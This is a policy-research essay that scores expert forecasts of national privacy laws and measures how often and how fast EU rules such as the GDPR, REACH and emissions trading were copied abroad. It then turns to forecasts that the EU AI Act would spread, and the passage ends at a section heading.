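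Pablo Palazzi, a lawyer in Buenos Aires, has written many of the Argentine entries in the IAPP's forecasts. In the first edition, *Global News Roundup* (2017), he expected a year of debate about replacing Argentina's privacy law. In *2018 global legislative predictions* (2018), he expected the government to send Congress a GDPR-style bill that year, which it did in September. He called 2019 a "landmark" year in *Global Legislative Predictions 2019* (2019), and wrote in *2020 Global Legislative Predictions* (2020) that people thought the bill would pass that year.

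The Argentine bill expired because neither house approved it by the end of the parliamentary year after its introduction. The privacy regulator drafted another, and in the IAPP's *2023 Global Legislative Predictions* (2023) Palazzi hoped it would be approved by the end of that year. The government sent it to Congress in mid-2023, but it also expired. Palazzi had predicted the government's actions well, but Congress passed neither bill, and at the end of 2025 Argentina still had its privacy law of 2000.

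### Scoring the predictions

Many entries are too vague to score, including the forecast of a "landmark" year. New Zealand's contributor hoped for a reform three years in a row. In 2019 the American contributor thought a federal law looked more likely than ever before, which could be true even if the chance was very small. OneTrust DataGuidance's *Privacy Roadmap 2020* (2020), a rival set of forecasts, said that data protection bills led legislative agendas in the Asia-Pacific region, and it is hard to think of a result that would have contradicted that.

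The two tables below cover the five editions already named and the IAPP's *2022 Global Legislative Predictions* (2022). They list predictions of whether a country's main privacy law for business or government, or a substantial amendment to it, would pass or take effect by a certain time. They leave out hopes, forecasts that a government would introduce a bill, dates already fixed in law, and the laws that EU members passed to apply the GDPR. If the contributor gave no month, the deadline is the end of the year.

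The first table has the forecasts that something would happen.

| Country and edition | What the contributor expected | Deadline | What happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2017 | A "fair bet" that reporting data breaches would become a legal duty | End of 2017 | Passed February 2017, applied from February 2018 | None |
| Mexico, 2017 | The country would "finally" have a law on data held by public bodies | End of 2017 | Published January 2017 | None |
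| India, 2018 | The drafting committee's chairman expected a law in force | End of 2018 | Passed August 2023 | 4 years 7 months, to passage alone |
| Chile, 2019 | Congress was likely to approve a reform | Mid-2019 | Passed August 2024 | 5 years 2 months |
| Argentina, 2020 | Approval thought likely | End of 2020 | Bill expired | Over 5 years |
| India, 2020 | Passage expected after a committee report | End of 2020 | Passed August 2023 | 2 years 7 months |
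| Japan, 2020 | Amendments would most likely take effect in 2021 | End of 2021 | In force April 2022 | 3 months |
| New Zealand, 2020 | New act likely to take effect in mid-2020 | Mid-2020 | In force December 2020 | 5 months |
| Switzerland, 2020 | Final vote likely in the spring session | March 2020 | Passed September 2020 | 6 months |
| Bermuda, 2022 | A 2016 act, or parts of it, likely to take effect | End of 2022 | In force January 2025 | 2 years |
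| Israel, 2022 | "A likelihood" of two amendments passing | End of 2022 | Reform passed August 2024 | 1 year 7 months |
| South Korea, 2022 | Large revision expected | End of 2022 | Passed February 2023 | 2 months |
| Turkey, 2022 | Revision anticipated in April | April 2022 | Narrower revision passed March 2024 | 1 year 10 months |
| Bermuda, 2023 | The government would "finally" start applying the act | End of 2023 | In force January 2025 | 1 year |
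| Canada, 2023 | "No good reason" why the bill should not be finalised | End of 2023 | Bill lapsed January 2025 | No law by the end of 2025 |
| Chile, 2023 | Passage expected | End of 2023 | Passed August 2024 | 8 months |
| Nigeria, 2023 | Signature expected in the first or second quarter | June 2023 | Signed June 2023 | None |

The second table has the forecasts that nothing would happen. All of them came true.

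| Country and edition | What the contributor expected | When the change came |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2018 | No changes from a review of the law would take effect that year | None by the end of 2025 |
| Canada, 2020 | No significant legislative change that year | None by the end of 2025 |
| Chile, 2020 | The reform was unlikely to be finished that year | August 2024 |
| Israel, 2020 | No GDPR-like law that year | August 2024, in part |
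| Zimbabwe, 2020 | The country would most likely remain without an adequate law | December 2021 |
| Mexico, 2022 | Progress on GDPR-style amendments was unlikely | March 2025, when a new law replaced the old one |
| Switzerland, 2022 | The new act would not apply before the second half of 2022 | September 2023 |
| United States, 2022 | A federal law was unlikely that year | None |

Three of the 17 positive forecasts came true on time (18%), compared with all eight negative ones, so the contributors were right 11 times out of 25. Someone who knew nothing about these countries and always answered "not by then" would have been right 22 times.

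Bad luck is unlikely to explain so many misses. If each positive forecast had a 60% chance of coming true, a modest reading of "likely" or "expected", three or fewer successes out of 17 would occur about once in 2,000 tries. That calculation assumes the forecasts were independent, but five of the 17 date from early 2020, just before the pandemic disrupted parliaments everywhere, and Chile, India and Bermuda each appear twice for essentially the same reform.

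The sample is also too small to give a reliable success rate. Even if the forecasts were independent, three successes out of 17 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 43%. Another reader would separate forecasts from hopes differently, and might add or remove several rows. The Australian forecast counts as a success only if it is judged by the date the law passed, since nobody had to report a breach until 2018. The tables cannot show whether contributors meant 55% or 90% by "likely", so they can't be used to test whether stronger wording went with better results. Despite these problems, the finding that experts in many countries expected laws too soon still holds.

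Half of the misses involved delays of more than a year and a half, but South Korea, Japan, New Zealand, Switzerland and Chile (in 2023) were late by eight months or less. Most of those bills were already far along. Both houses of the Swiss parliament had approved versions of their bill, New Zealand's had completed its second reading, and Chile's needed only a joint committee to settle the differences between the two chambers. The forecasts that missed by four years or more concerned bills in their early stages or, in India's case, a law that nobody had yet drafted, so a bill's stage is more useful to a forecaster than how confident local experts sound.

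### Chile, Canada and India

The Chilean government introduced its reform in 2017. The contributor who expected approval by mid-2019 thought a run of cybersecurity incidents had finally got the authorities' attention. Mass protests that October led to talks on a new constitution, and a year later he correctly expected pensions, education and health care to come first. The Senate and the lower house then passed different texts, and Congress finished the work only in August 2024, more than seven years after the reform was introduced. The government published the law that December, to take effect on 1 December 2026.

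Canada's contributor, Shaun Brown, was cautious and mostly right. In 2020 he called the revision of the federal law a "slow march" and expected only consultations. The government introduced a bill that November, but it lapsed when the prime minister called an election in 2021. A second bill followed in June 2022. Brown saw no election coming soon and this time expected a result, but the bill was still in committee when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. At the end of 2025 the federal law was still the one passed in 2000. Quebec passed a stricter provincial law in 2021 and phased it in over three years.

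Forecasts about India had the largest errors. In August 2017 its Supreme Court ruled that privacy was a fundamental right, and the government appointed a committee under a retired judge, B.N. Srikrishna, to draft a law. Srikrishna expected the law to be in force by the end of 2018, but his committee only published its draft that year, and the government didn't introduce a bill until December 2019. The opposition protested, and the bill went to a parliamentary committee that was expected to report by spring 2020 but didn't do so until December 2021.

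Pranav Rai, who wrote several of the Indian entries, warned readers in 2020 to take predictions about Indian legislation "with a pinch of salt". In 2022 he expected the bill to keep moving towards passage, though unevenly. The government withdrew it that August. In November it published a draft with 30 sections instead of more than 90, and Parliament passed a version of that draft nine months later. In November 2025 the government issued rules that set May 2027 as the starting date for most companies' duties. Srikrishna had forecast when a law would be in force, and by that measure the delay will be more than eight years.

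### What the errors have in common

Several of the contributors whose forecasts were wrong had relied on an official timetable. Srikrishna's date was one, and the Turkish forecast of April 2022 came from a justice ministry schedule. Such dates reflect what a government wants, but they are a poor guide to how much time a parliament will give to privacy, which rarely decides an election and is easy to postpone. Israel's amendments were delayed through repeated elections, and Chile's legislators put pensions ahead of their privacy bill.

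Privacy laws often took effect years after they passed. Bermuda's legislature had passed its act in 2016, so the contributor was forecasting only when the government would apply it, and she was wrong twice. South Africa's act of 2013 became fully enforceable in 2021. Thailand adopted a law in 2019 with a one-year grace period, then postponed the law until June 2022 because of the pandemic and delays in setting up its regulator.

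European institutions also acted later than contributors expected. In 2018 the Belgian contributor expected negotiators to finish the ePrivacy Regulation, a companion to the GDPR on cookies and electronic messages, within the year. The Cypriot and Italian contributors expected it in 2019. The European Commission abandoned it in 2025. The Swiss contributor wrote in 2020 that the Commission would decide that May whether Switzerland could keep its adequacy decision, but the Commission didn't publish its review until January 2024.

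That review also weakened one of the main reasons for expecting quick reform. Contributors in Canada and New Zealand had worried that their countries might lose their adequacy decisions if their laws fell too far behind the GDPR. The Commission renewed all 11 older decisions it examined, including those for Argentina and Canada, neither of which had passed its reform. Israel had added protections for data from Europe, and its decision was renewed seven months before its parliament passed the wider amendments. The threat of losing access to European data may have prompted governments to draft these bills, but it evidently did not force legislatures to pass them quickly.

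Some bills moved faster than expected. In January 2018 Renato Leite Monteiro described two rival Brazilian bills, one of which did not create an independent regulator, and predicted a "tumultuous" year. Brazil passed its law that August. A year later Monteiro admitted that nobody could have guessed it and that he had always considered his predictions wild guesses. India's final bill also moved quickly after years of delay. Experts seem to have been poor at predicting timing in general, and their errors look optimistic partly because a bill can pass years after the predicted date but only slightly before it.

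Nigeria is the best example of a precise forecast that proved correct. Its president refused to sign a data protection bill in 2019. By early 2023, a new bill had government backing, the Senate had promised to pass it within 30 days of its introduction, and the legislature's term was about to end. The contributors expected a signature by the middle of the year, and a new president signed the law on 12 June. Contributors writing about other countries rarely had both a willing government and a fixed legislative deadline to base a forecast on.

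Forecasts of AI laws have already been wrong in a similar way. In the 2023 edition, the Brazilian contributor thought the Senate's draft AI bill would probably become law that year. The Senate approved a bill only in December 2024, and the lower house was still considering it a year later.

### How many pending bills became law

The IAPP's contributors chose which bills to write about and may have preferred those that seemed to be advancing. Swift, reporting on Greenleaf's March 2023 survey, named 17 countries that had no data privacy law but were considering one. That list was drawn up for another purpose, so it avoids part of this selection problem.

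| Result by the end of 2025 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law passed in 2023 | Guyana, Jordan |
| Law passed in 2024 | El Salvador, Ethiopia, Malawi |
| Law made in 2025 | Bangladesh (by ordinance), Brunei |
| Passed by parliament in 2025, awaiting the president's assent when Greenleaf counted it | The Gambia |
| Apparently no general law | Bolivia, Cambodia, Guatemala, Honduras, Iran, Kuwait, Pakistan, South Sudan, Suriname |

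Eight of the 17 (47%) had legislated within about two and three-quarter years, so the share by late 2026 is at least that high. A stricter count of six (35%) would leave out the Gambia, and also Bangladesh, where an interim government issued the ordinance without an elected parliament.

If the chance of passage was the same each year, the generous count implies

1 − (9/17)^(1/2.75) ≈ 0.21,

or about 21% a year for each country. The strict count gives about 15%. Both are close to the 18% success rate of the IAPP's positive forecasts, most of which looked about a year ahead, although many of those concerned revisions of existing laws. At these rates a country with a pending bill has a 56% to 69% chance of passing it within five years. "They will probably pass it" is then a reasonable forecast for a five-year period and a poor one for the next 12 months.

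Pending bills do seem useful for forecasting. About 56 UN members had no privacy law in early 2023, and Greenleaf's total rose by ten over the next two years. This suggests that countries without a law, with or without a bill, passed one at a rate of roughly 9% a year. The comparison is rough because Greenleaf also counts some territories and other places outside the UN.

What counted as a "bill" varied widely, though. Bolivia's was a government agency's draft that experts were still discussing, but its IAPP contributor expected 2023 to bring important changes and thought the legislature might review the text that year. Ethiopia had published its draft in 2020, and its contributor only hoped for a breakthrough in 2023. Ethiopia's parliament passed its law in April 2024, while Bolivia still had none at the end of 2025. Pakistan's cabinet approved a bill in July 2023, which would have looked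 like a strong sign that a law was coming, but parliament did not pass it.

### The United States

American forecasters considered every year whether Congress would pass a general privacy law, and it never did. After the optimism of 2019, the 2020 edition mentioned two new Senate bills but predicted only that more states would write their own laws, which they did. The IAPP article *2021 best chance for federal privacy legislation* (2021) was more hopeful. It quoted a specialist who argued that if Washington state passed its privacy bill, momentum towards a federal law would increase significantly. Washington's bill failed again that year, and although Virginia and Colorado passed privacy laws, Congress did not follow.

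In the same article, John Verdi of the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, said he expected China to pass a comprehensive law in 2021, which it did that August. He also thought India was "very close", but its law passed two and a half years later.

Expectations for Congress had fallen by December 2021, when the editorial director of the IAPP (2021) told readers in a column not to expect a federal law in 2022. The 2022 edition made the same forecast, citing the pandemic and the midterm elections, and added that two or three states might well pass comprehensive laws that year. Both the federal and state forecasts were right. Utah and Connecticut passed comprehensive laws and Congress did not, though it came closer in 2022 than in the years when the IAPP's writers were hopeful.

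None of these writers gave a probability, so their forecasts have no Brier score, but hypothetical forecasts show how much optimism would have hurt accuracy. No law passed in any of the seven years from 2019 to 2025. A forecaster who put the chance at 10% each year would have scored 0.01, close to perfect on a scale where 0 is best. One who put it at 60% would have scored 0.36, worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every year.

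## How often rules spread, how long it took and what drove adoption

The forecasts so far are hard to compare because they concern different countries and events. The table therefore covers a fixed group, the 16 G20 member countries outside the EU, which include most of the markets the forecasters had in mind. It shows how many of them had reached each rung of the ladder by December 2026. "At least" marks a count that may miss some countries, and a dash means the rung does not apply or there is no usable count. For rung 4, the table counts countries where the law's main duties apply, because comparable figures on enforcement are scarce.

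| EU rule | Forecast or aim | Years since EU adoption | 1. Any law | 2. Distinctive features | 3. Judged equivalent | 4. In force | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy (Directive 1995, GDPR 2016) | Laws in almost all important economies by 2023; GDPR as "global gold standard" | 31 and 10 | 15 | – | 7 | 14 | First right, second partly right |
| REACH (2006) | "People will follow ours" | 20 | At least 7 | 3 | – | 1 | Mostly wrong |
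| Hazardous substances in electronics, RoHS (2003) | No dated forecast | 23 | At least 7 | At least 6 | – | – | Spread widely |
| Emissions trading (2003) | A market across the OECD by 2015 | 23 | At least 8 | – | 0 | At least 5 | Trading spread, the common market did not |
| Emissions trading for intercontinental flights (2008) | A model for the rest of the world | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Wrong |

The 16 economies include Britain, which inherited most of these laws from its time in the EU. Of the other 15, only South Korea and Turkey have copied REACH. The seven economies with an EU adequacy decision for privacy include the United States, which has only a partial one.

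### Base rates

Pooling the five rules across 16 major economies gives a rough base rate. At least 37 of the 80 pairs of a rule and a country (46%) reached rung 1. Four of the rules have a usable count or range for rung 2, which gives 64 pairs. Between 9 (14%) and 24 (38%) of these reached rung 2, depending on how many of the 15 privacy laws had the GDPR's distinctive features. Formal acceptance by the EU was possible for privacy and the two emissions rules, and it happened in 7 of 48 pairs (15%), all for privacy.

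These percentages are based on only five rules, and the privacy rule strongly affects them. Without it, the rung 1 figure drops from 46% to 34%.

Privacy is the only area where adoption can be measured against the whole world. The UN has 166 members outside the EU. About 110 of them (66%) had a privacy law in 2023 (rung 1), at most 67 (40%) had one that showed significant GDPR influence (rung 2), and 12 (7%) now have an adequacy decision (rung 3). The 67 may be too high because Greenleaf's list of GDPR-influenced laws may include a few territories that are not UN members. A forecast that a typical country will follow Europe on privacy is therefore probably right on rung 1, probably wrong on rung 2 and almost certainly wrong on rung 3.

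Large economies are much more likely to have an adequacy decision. Seven of the 16 have one (44%), compared with five of the other 150 countries (3%): Andorra, Israel, New Zealand, Switzerland and Uruguay. So a base rate for all countries would be far too low for Japan, and a base rate for the G20 would be far too high for Kenya.

### How long it took

The quickest large countries to follow European rules took between two and nine years. Brazil passed a law closely resembling the GDPR two years after the EU did. South Korea took four years to follow the EU's rule on hazardous substances in electronics and seven to follow REACH. Australia legislated for emissions trading eight years after Europe, but later repealed its law, and South Korea did so after nine years. Other countries took longer. Turkey adopted its version of REACH after 11 years, and China began applying limits on hazardous substances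 in electronics 16 years after the EU adopted its own.

The stages after a law passes add more years. Brazil received an adequacy decision almost seven and a half years after passing its privacy law. South Korea's 2013 chemicals act will not apply in full until 2030.

Adoption also needs a rate, because "half of countries within 20 years" says little about what the rest will do next. The right denominator is the number of countries that do not yet have a law, since only they can adopt a first one. Greenleaf counted 162 countries with a privacy law in March 2023 and 172 in March 2025. His list includes about 25 places that are not UN members, so a reasonable total is 193 + 25 = 218. On that basis 56 places had no law in March 2023, and 46 had none two years later. If each had the same chance every year, that chance was

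1 − (46/56)^(1/2) ≈ 0.094,

or 9.4% a year. The same sum for earlier periods gives the following.

| Period | Without a law at the start | New laws | New laws per year | Yearly chance for each country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2013 to early 2019 | 119 | 33 | 6.0 | 5.7% |
| Early 2019 to early 2021 | 86 | 13 | 6.5 | 7.9% |
| Early 2021 to March 2023 | 73 | 17 | 7.7 | 11% |
| March 2023 to March 2025 | 56 | 10 | 5.0 | 9.4% |

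Countries without a law were more likely to pass one in the two years covered by the last row than in the 2010s. That row has the fewest new laws per year because fewer countries were left without one.

At a steady 5.4 new laws a year, the total would reach about 198 by the end of 2029. If each remaining country instead keeps a 9.4% chance of passing a law each year, the expected total is about 189, because fewer countries remain each year. Using the IAPP's larger total of 240 jurisdictions raises this only to 191. Greenleaf and Cottier's forecast of more than 200 by the end of the decade therefore looks more likely to fail than the simple yearly average suggests. The countries still without a law may also be less likely to pass one than earlier adopters were, which would lower the total further.

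### The rules that nobody expected to spread

All these figures are a poor guide to how often rules spread, because the rules in the table are there only because somebody thought they might go global. The choice of cases in books on the Brussels Effect creates much the same problem. Bradford wrote about competition, privacy, chemicals and food because European influence was visible there. That is a sensible way to explain how the effect works, and she did name areas, such as labour law, where she expected none.

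An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose the EU adopts 200 rules and 20 of them spread. An author writes a book about 12 famous ones, nine of which spread. The share that spread is 75% in the book but 10% across all 200 rules. A reader who applied the 75% to the next EU rule would greatly overestimate its chance of spreading, even though every chapter of the book was accurate.

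The original example of the California Effect was car emissions, where California did lead, but that example seems to have been a bad guide to environmental policy in general. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, looked more broadly at what each US state's environmental rules cost industry from 1977 to 1994. They found that California played a minor role at best.

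The best remedy is to start from a complete list of rules of some kind, including the routine ones. Rocha and Thakur's *Economic Integration and Diffusion of Regulatory Standards* comes close. It follows 19 types of technical rule from a UN trade database, such as labelling, testing, packaging and limits on certain substances, across 92 countries and 5,675 product categories from 1995 to 2019. The database includes rules regardless of how widely they spread. For packaged insulin, the most heavily regulated product, labelling rules went from 5% of countries in 1975 to 20% in 1994. Some rules on production processes had still not reached 10% by 2019.

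Even this does not give a base rate for EU rules. The data show that a country has a labelling requirement for a product, but they include little about how strict it is and do not show whether it came from the EU. To calculate a base rate, someone would have to list every rule of one kind that the EU adopted in, say, 2000 to 2010, then check whether the same set of foreign countries had each rule 15 years later. Until someone does this, the shares in the first table are best read as upper limits for an ordinary EU rule, though they may be about right for a rule as prominent as the ones they come from.

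### What the statistics say about exports

A complete list of rules allows a good test of what causes adoption. Rocha and Thakur tested whether countries adopt a rule sooner when more of their exports already have to meet it abroad. Trade and regulation can influence each other, and neighbours tend to trade with each other and think alike, so Rocha and Thakur isolated the part of trade that follows from geography and changes in transport technology. By this method, a one-standard-deviation rise in the share of exports that must comply raised the chance of adoption by 6% to 12% of its average level. A second method, which uses the timing of adoption, gave 26% to 34%.

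These effects are modest. If a country had a 5% chance of adopting a rule in a given year, they would raise it to between 5.3% and 5.6% by the first method's estimate, and to between 6.3% and 6.7% by the second's. Imports had a weaker and less reliable influence than exports. The effect was stronger for rules about the product itself than for rules about how a factory makes it, and stronger for finished goods than for components. Rocha and Thakur attribute both differences to how easily an inspector can verify compliance. That explanation fits the contrast between the electronics rule, which a laboratory can check, and REACH, which depends on dossiers.

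The effect looks larger for cars. In *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, Perkins and Neumayer (2010) studied up to 147 developing countries and graded their emission limits for new petrol cars from 0 (weaker than the EU's Euro 1 standard) to 4 (equal to Euro 4). Most of the countries with such limits had based them on the EU's. They also added up each country's exports of cars and parts, giving more weight to exports to countries with stricter limits. In 2008, a country one standard deviation higher on this measure had 90% higher odds of having limits one grade stricter.

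A 90% rise in the odds would take a probability of 20% to about 32%, not 38%. The result held up in a harder test that followed the same countries from 1993 to 2008, which removed any fixed differences between them. Foreign investment in the car industry was associated with 45% higher odds in 2008, but it had no significant effect in the harder test, possibly because the investment data had many gaps. Car exports to places with strict car rules helped explain a country's standards in 2008, but its general openness to trade did not.

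Saikawa (2013) studied 129 countries over 20 years and similarly found that pressure from importing countries led even poor countries to adopt rich countries' standards. Neither study shows who pushed for the standards inside each government. Perkins and Neumayer think exporters lobby for stricter rules at home, but acknowledge that officials may just copy the rules of their main export markets.

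Companies that already meet foreign rules have sometimes lobbied for similar rules at home. Perkins and Neumayer recount that German carmakers, which already built cars to American limits, strengthened their government's push for stricter European rules in the 1980s. In that case, the rules spread from the United States to Europe. They also report that German restrictions on leather led India to ban the same chemicals. India's leather trade depended heavily on German buyers, whereas American chemical companies sold only a small part of their output in Europe and saw no reason to ask for an American version of REACH.

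Cha and Koo (2020), in *Who Embraces Technical Barriers to Trade?*, ranked countries by how closely they had aligned their policies with REACH and tested three explanations. They found strong support for communication across borders and competition for export markets, but membership of intergovernmental institutions made no statistically significant difference. The findings fit South Korea, whose officials both admired the policy and worried about their exporters. But a statistically significant effect, though unlikely to be chance, may still be small. The ranking also depends on what counts as alignment, which is hard to decide for countries like China and Japan.

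### Telling learning from imitation

*Transnational diffusion*, a survey of the research, gives four reasons a government might adopt a neighbour's rule: it has seen that the rule works (learning), it fears losing business (competition), it wants to look modern (emulation), or it has no choice (coercion). All four predict that a country is more likely to act once others have, so researchers cannot tell from a map of adoptions which reasons applied.

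*The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) is the clearest attempt to separate the mechanisms by which policies spread. It followed three kinds of anti-smoking rule in the 675 largest US cities from 1975 to 2000 and measured each mechanism on its own.

| Mechanism | What they measured | Effect on the odds of adoption, tested alone |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Share of the state's population already living under such a local rule | 49% higher for each 10 percentage points |
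| Competition | People in cities within 10 miles without the rule, relative to the city's own population | 33% lower for a one-standard-deviation rise |
| Imitation | Whether the nearest larger city had the rule | About three times as high |
| Coercion | Whether the state had its own law, or barred local ones | 26% lower, or 94% lower |

The measures are based on the idea that a city can learn from cities anywhere in the state but loses restaurant customers only to nearby places, and that a small town that wants to look like a leader copies a bigger one.

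When Shipan and Volden tested all four mechanisms together, the imitation effect shrank by more than half, from about three times the odds of adoption to about 1.6 times, because much of what had looked like imitation was learning. A town that merely copies its big neighbour should do so quickly or lose interest, and the imitation effect did fall by nearly half when they looked two years later, while the learning and competition effects fell by less than a quarter. Larger cities learned more than smaller ones and imitated less.

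This method would be harder to apply to privacy. Shipan and Volden could not observe learning directly, so they measured the opportunity to learn. They argued that this was reasonable because studies had found that smoking restrictions work and few cities had repealed them. There is much less agreement about what privacy laws achieve, so a government that sees 100 of them may have learned only that they are popular. Coercion also worked differently, since American states mostly stopped cities from restricting smoking, while the EU is supposed to make other countries adopt privacy laws.

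The wording of privacy laws offers some evidence of how they spread. McNicholas and Crum (2024), in *The Political Economy of Data Protection Laws*, compared the texts by computer. One of their measures, the Jaccard distance, is the share of the distinct pieces of text in two laws that appear in only one of them. Identical laws score 0 and laws with nothing in common score 1. India's Companies Act of 1956, a known copy of a British act, scores 0.54 against the original, while two unrelated tax provisions from the United States and Germany score 0.93.

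The average distance between two data protection laws was 0.75, and about 14% of pairs were closer than 0.69. McNicholas and Crum found more near-copies than at any earlier time. But countries' laws tended to resemble others in their region more than the EU's. For example, Antigua and Barbuda and Barbados share an unusual ground for using personal data, "to administer justice", while Zambia and Zimbabwe both use "public interest". Zambia also adopted the duty to assess risky projects in advance, but Zimbabwe did not. An EU rule may therefore reach a country through its neighbours, with some parts left out.

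McNicholas and Crum conclude that emulation drives many new laws, since the four most similar pairs of laws were on average only 3.5 years apart, which is hardly enough time to see what a law does. The gap was more than eight years for a set of American gambling agreements. The inference is reasonable but not strong, because it rests on only four pairs and there are other possible explanations. A small country with few lawyers may sensibly copy a tested text without waiting for results, and two neighbours may have used the same regional model law.

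### Weighing the drivers

Of the possible drivers of adoption, dependence on EU trade has the best statistical support. It helps explain the spread of rules on goods, including South Korea's and Turkey's chemicals laws, the electronics rule and car emissions rules. It also explains why some rules failed to spread, such as those on genetically modified soya, which Brazil could keep selling to Europe. Trade explains less about privacy rules, because companies can easily follow different rules in different markets and many adopting countries export few digital services.

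A reward for matching EU law ought to matter more for privacy, and adequacy status does seem to have some value. Ferracane (2023) estimated that about 7% of digital value-added trade shifted towards the group of countries with that status. The gain appeared to be linked to the EU's arrangement with American companies, which let them outsource data work to other members of the group more cheaply. Schwartz (2019) found that adequacy gave the EU significant leverage in negotiations with Japan and the United States, but that the EU applied the test flexibly and accepted different ways of meeting it. That flexibility made agreements possible but weakened the pressure to copy EU law. Argentina and Canada have kept their status for more than 20 years without passing their planned reforms.

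Countries adopt rules faster when the reward is larger. *International Coercion and the Diffusion of Regulatory Data Protection* examines exclusive rights over the test data that drug companies submit to regulators, not privacy rules. Countries that signed a trade agreement with the United States or applied to join the EU were more likely to adopt these rights, and EU applicants did so on average four years before they joined. The study found no evidence that learning or mimicry drove adoption. EU membership is a much larger reward than an adequacy decision, and very few countries can hope for it, so EU applicants are a poor reference class for most of the world.

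An older international treaty can do much to spread similar rules before the EU acts. Siegmann and Anderljung attribute most of the copying of European privacy law to the appeal of the blueprint, and trace that appeal back to Convention 108 in 1981. *From Brussels Effect to Gravity Assists* (2023) points out that Bennett had already listed five explanations for similar privacy laws in 1992, including harmonisation by international organisations and contact between specialists in different countries. The UN's work on chemicals encouraged reform but did not lead most countries to copy REACH. Cha and Koo's weak result for intergovernmental institutions is consistent with this. Treaties seem to help countries reach rung 1 more than they help spread any one regulator's particular design.

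Administrative capacity matters most on rung 4. Indonesia could pass a privacy law without a regulator, and Britain could keep the text of REACH without enough people to run it. Judging by the smaller governments that Shipan and Volden studied, a lack of staff may speed up copying, because a ready-made text saves work, but it then slows every later step. Limited capacity is also a reason to expect short rules to spread more easily than long ones.

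Domestic industry can push for a rule, as the German carmakers did, or against it, as American chemical companies successfully did. Some rules also benefit local businesses. Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026), in *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, followed data-centre openings in 158 countries and found no response to transfer rules in most of them. In what they call downstream economies, however, about a third more data centres opened after a country tightened its rules to the GDPR's level. A government could therefore copy the GDPR in the hope of attracting data centres, even if it cared little about the EU.

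American opposition has rarely stopped other countries from copying European rules. The United States lobbied against REACH and its commerce secretary attacked the GDPR, yet South Korea, a close ally, followed both. Washington also backed a rival privacy scheme for the Asia-Pacific region, but Canada, Japan and South Korea, which joined it, hold EU adequacy decisions as well. The United States helped to block the airline rule, which applied to its own companies, but China and India objected to that rule too.

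A forecaster could not have used any of these drivers to predict the year in which a law would pass. They are more useful for predicting which countries will eventually act, but several can apply to the same country. South Korea, for example, trades heavily with Europe, has a capable civil service, admires some European policies and wanted an adequacy decision, so we cannot tell from its record which of these mattered most.

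### Experts and base rates

Experts in general make errors like those of the privacy lawyers who expected bills to pass too soon. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 specialists in politics and economics. About 15% of the events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of those they called certain did not. On average, the specialists did worse than simple formulas that extended recent trends. Those who relied on one big idea did worse than those who drew on several, which is a reason for caution with any single theory of how rules spread, including Bradford's.

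Research on planning explains the lawyers' errors better than Tetlock's work does, because the lawyers erred mostly in one direction, while his experts were overconfident in both. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they would finish their theses (*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, 1994). The students expected to need 34 days on average but took 55, and only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted. People who know a project well tend to imagine the steps to its completion and think too little about how long similar projects took. Lawyers who know a bill in detail are in much the same position.

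The usual remedy is to start with a base rate and adjust it for the case at hand. Forecasters can be taught to do this, at least a little. In a forecasting tournament that American intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015, Welton Chang and colleagues gave some volunteers about an hour of training, which included advice on finding comparable past cases. Their study, *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), found that the training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%.

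Using a base rate could have improved forecasts about privacy bills even more. Of the IAPP contributors' 17 forecasts that a law would pass or take effect on time, three came true. If "likely" meant 70%, their Brier score was 0.42. A forecaster who gave each a 20% chance, roughly the yearly rate at which a separate group of 17 countries passed their pending bills, would have scored a better 0.15. This comparison somewhat overstates the base rate's advantage, because the data on the separate group date from 2023 and nobody could have used them in 2018.

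A base rate can also mislead when the world is changing, as the average since 1973 would have misled someone forecasting privacy laws in 2013. Forecasters should adjust the base rate using facts that have mattered before, such as the stage a bill has reached. A forecaster who started from 20% for Nigeria's privacy bill in early 2023 would have had good reason to raise the estimate well above that.

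## 2021 to 2024: forecasts that the EU's AI Act would spread

Even before drafting began, European leaders wanted an AI law that other countries would follow. Siegmann and Anderljung recount that Ursula von der Leyen and Angela Merkel called on the EU in 2019 to create a GDPR for AI. In April 2021 the European Commission, by then led by von der Leyen, proposed the AI Act, and its executive vice-president Margrethe Vestager said the EU was "spearheading the development of new global norms". In September 2023, eight months before the Council gave the Act final approval, von der Leyen called it "already a blueprint for the whole world".

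None of these statements included a date or a list of countries. Researchers began publishing more careful forecasts in 2022, but most were about a draft of the Act that the EU later changed.

### The Act as proposed and as adopted

The proposal sorted AI systems by risk and put heavier duties on riskier ones. Negotiators kept that structure and added separate duties for general-purpose models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT.

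| Category | Proposal of April 2021 | Main changes by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Harmful subliminal manipulation, social scoring by public authorities, and live biometric identification by police in public places (with exceptions) | Ban on social scoring extended to companies; new bans, for example on emotion recognition at work and in schools |
| High-risk systems | Seven requirements for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and machinery, and in listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and border control | Exemptions for systems in the listed uses that pose no significant risk |
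| Systems with transparency duties | People must know when they are dealing with a chatbot, a deepfake or emotion recognition | Generated content must also carry a machine-readable mark |
| General-purpose models | No specific rules | Documentation and copyright duties for most developers, plus testing and incident reports for the most powerful models |
| Everything else | Voluntary codes | Little change |

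The seven requirements for high-risk systems cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and security. In most cases the company checks its own system against them, then attaches the CE mark and puts the system on sale. The Act also applies to companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their system's output.

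The Commission expected only 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market to be high-risk. Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU's share of the world AI market at 15% to 22%, depending on the method. Multiplying the two ranges suggests that the Act's heaviest duties would apply directly to between 0.8% and 3.3% of the world market. The GDPR, by contrast, covers nearly every organisation that handles data about people in Europe. The Commission estimated that compliance would add 6% to 10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system, while a study it had commissioned estimated up to 17%.

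### What Siegmann and Anderljung predicted for each kind of rule

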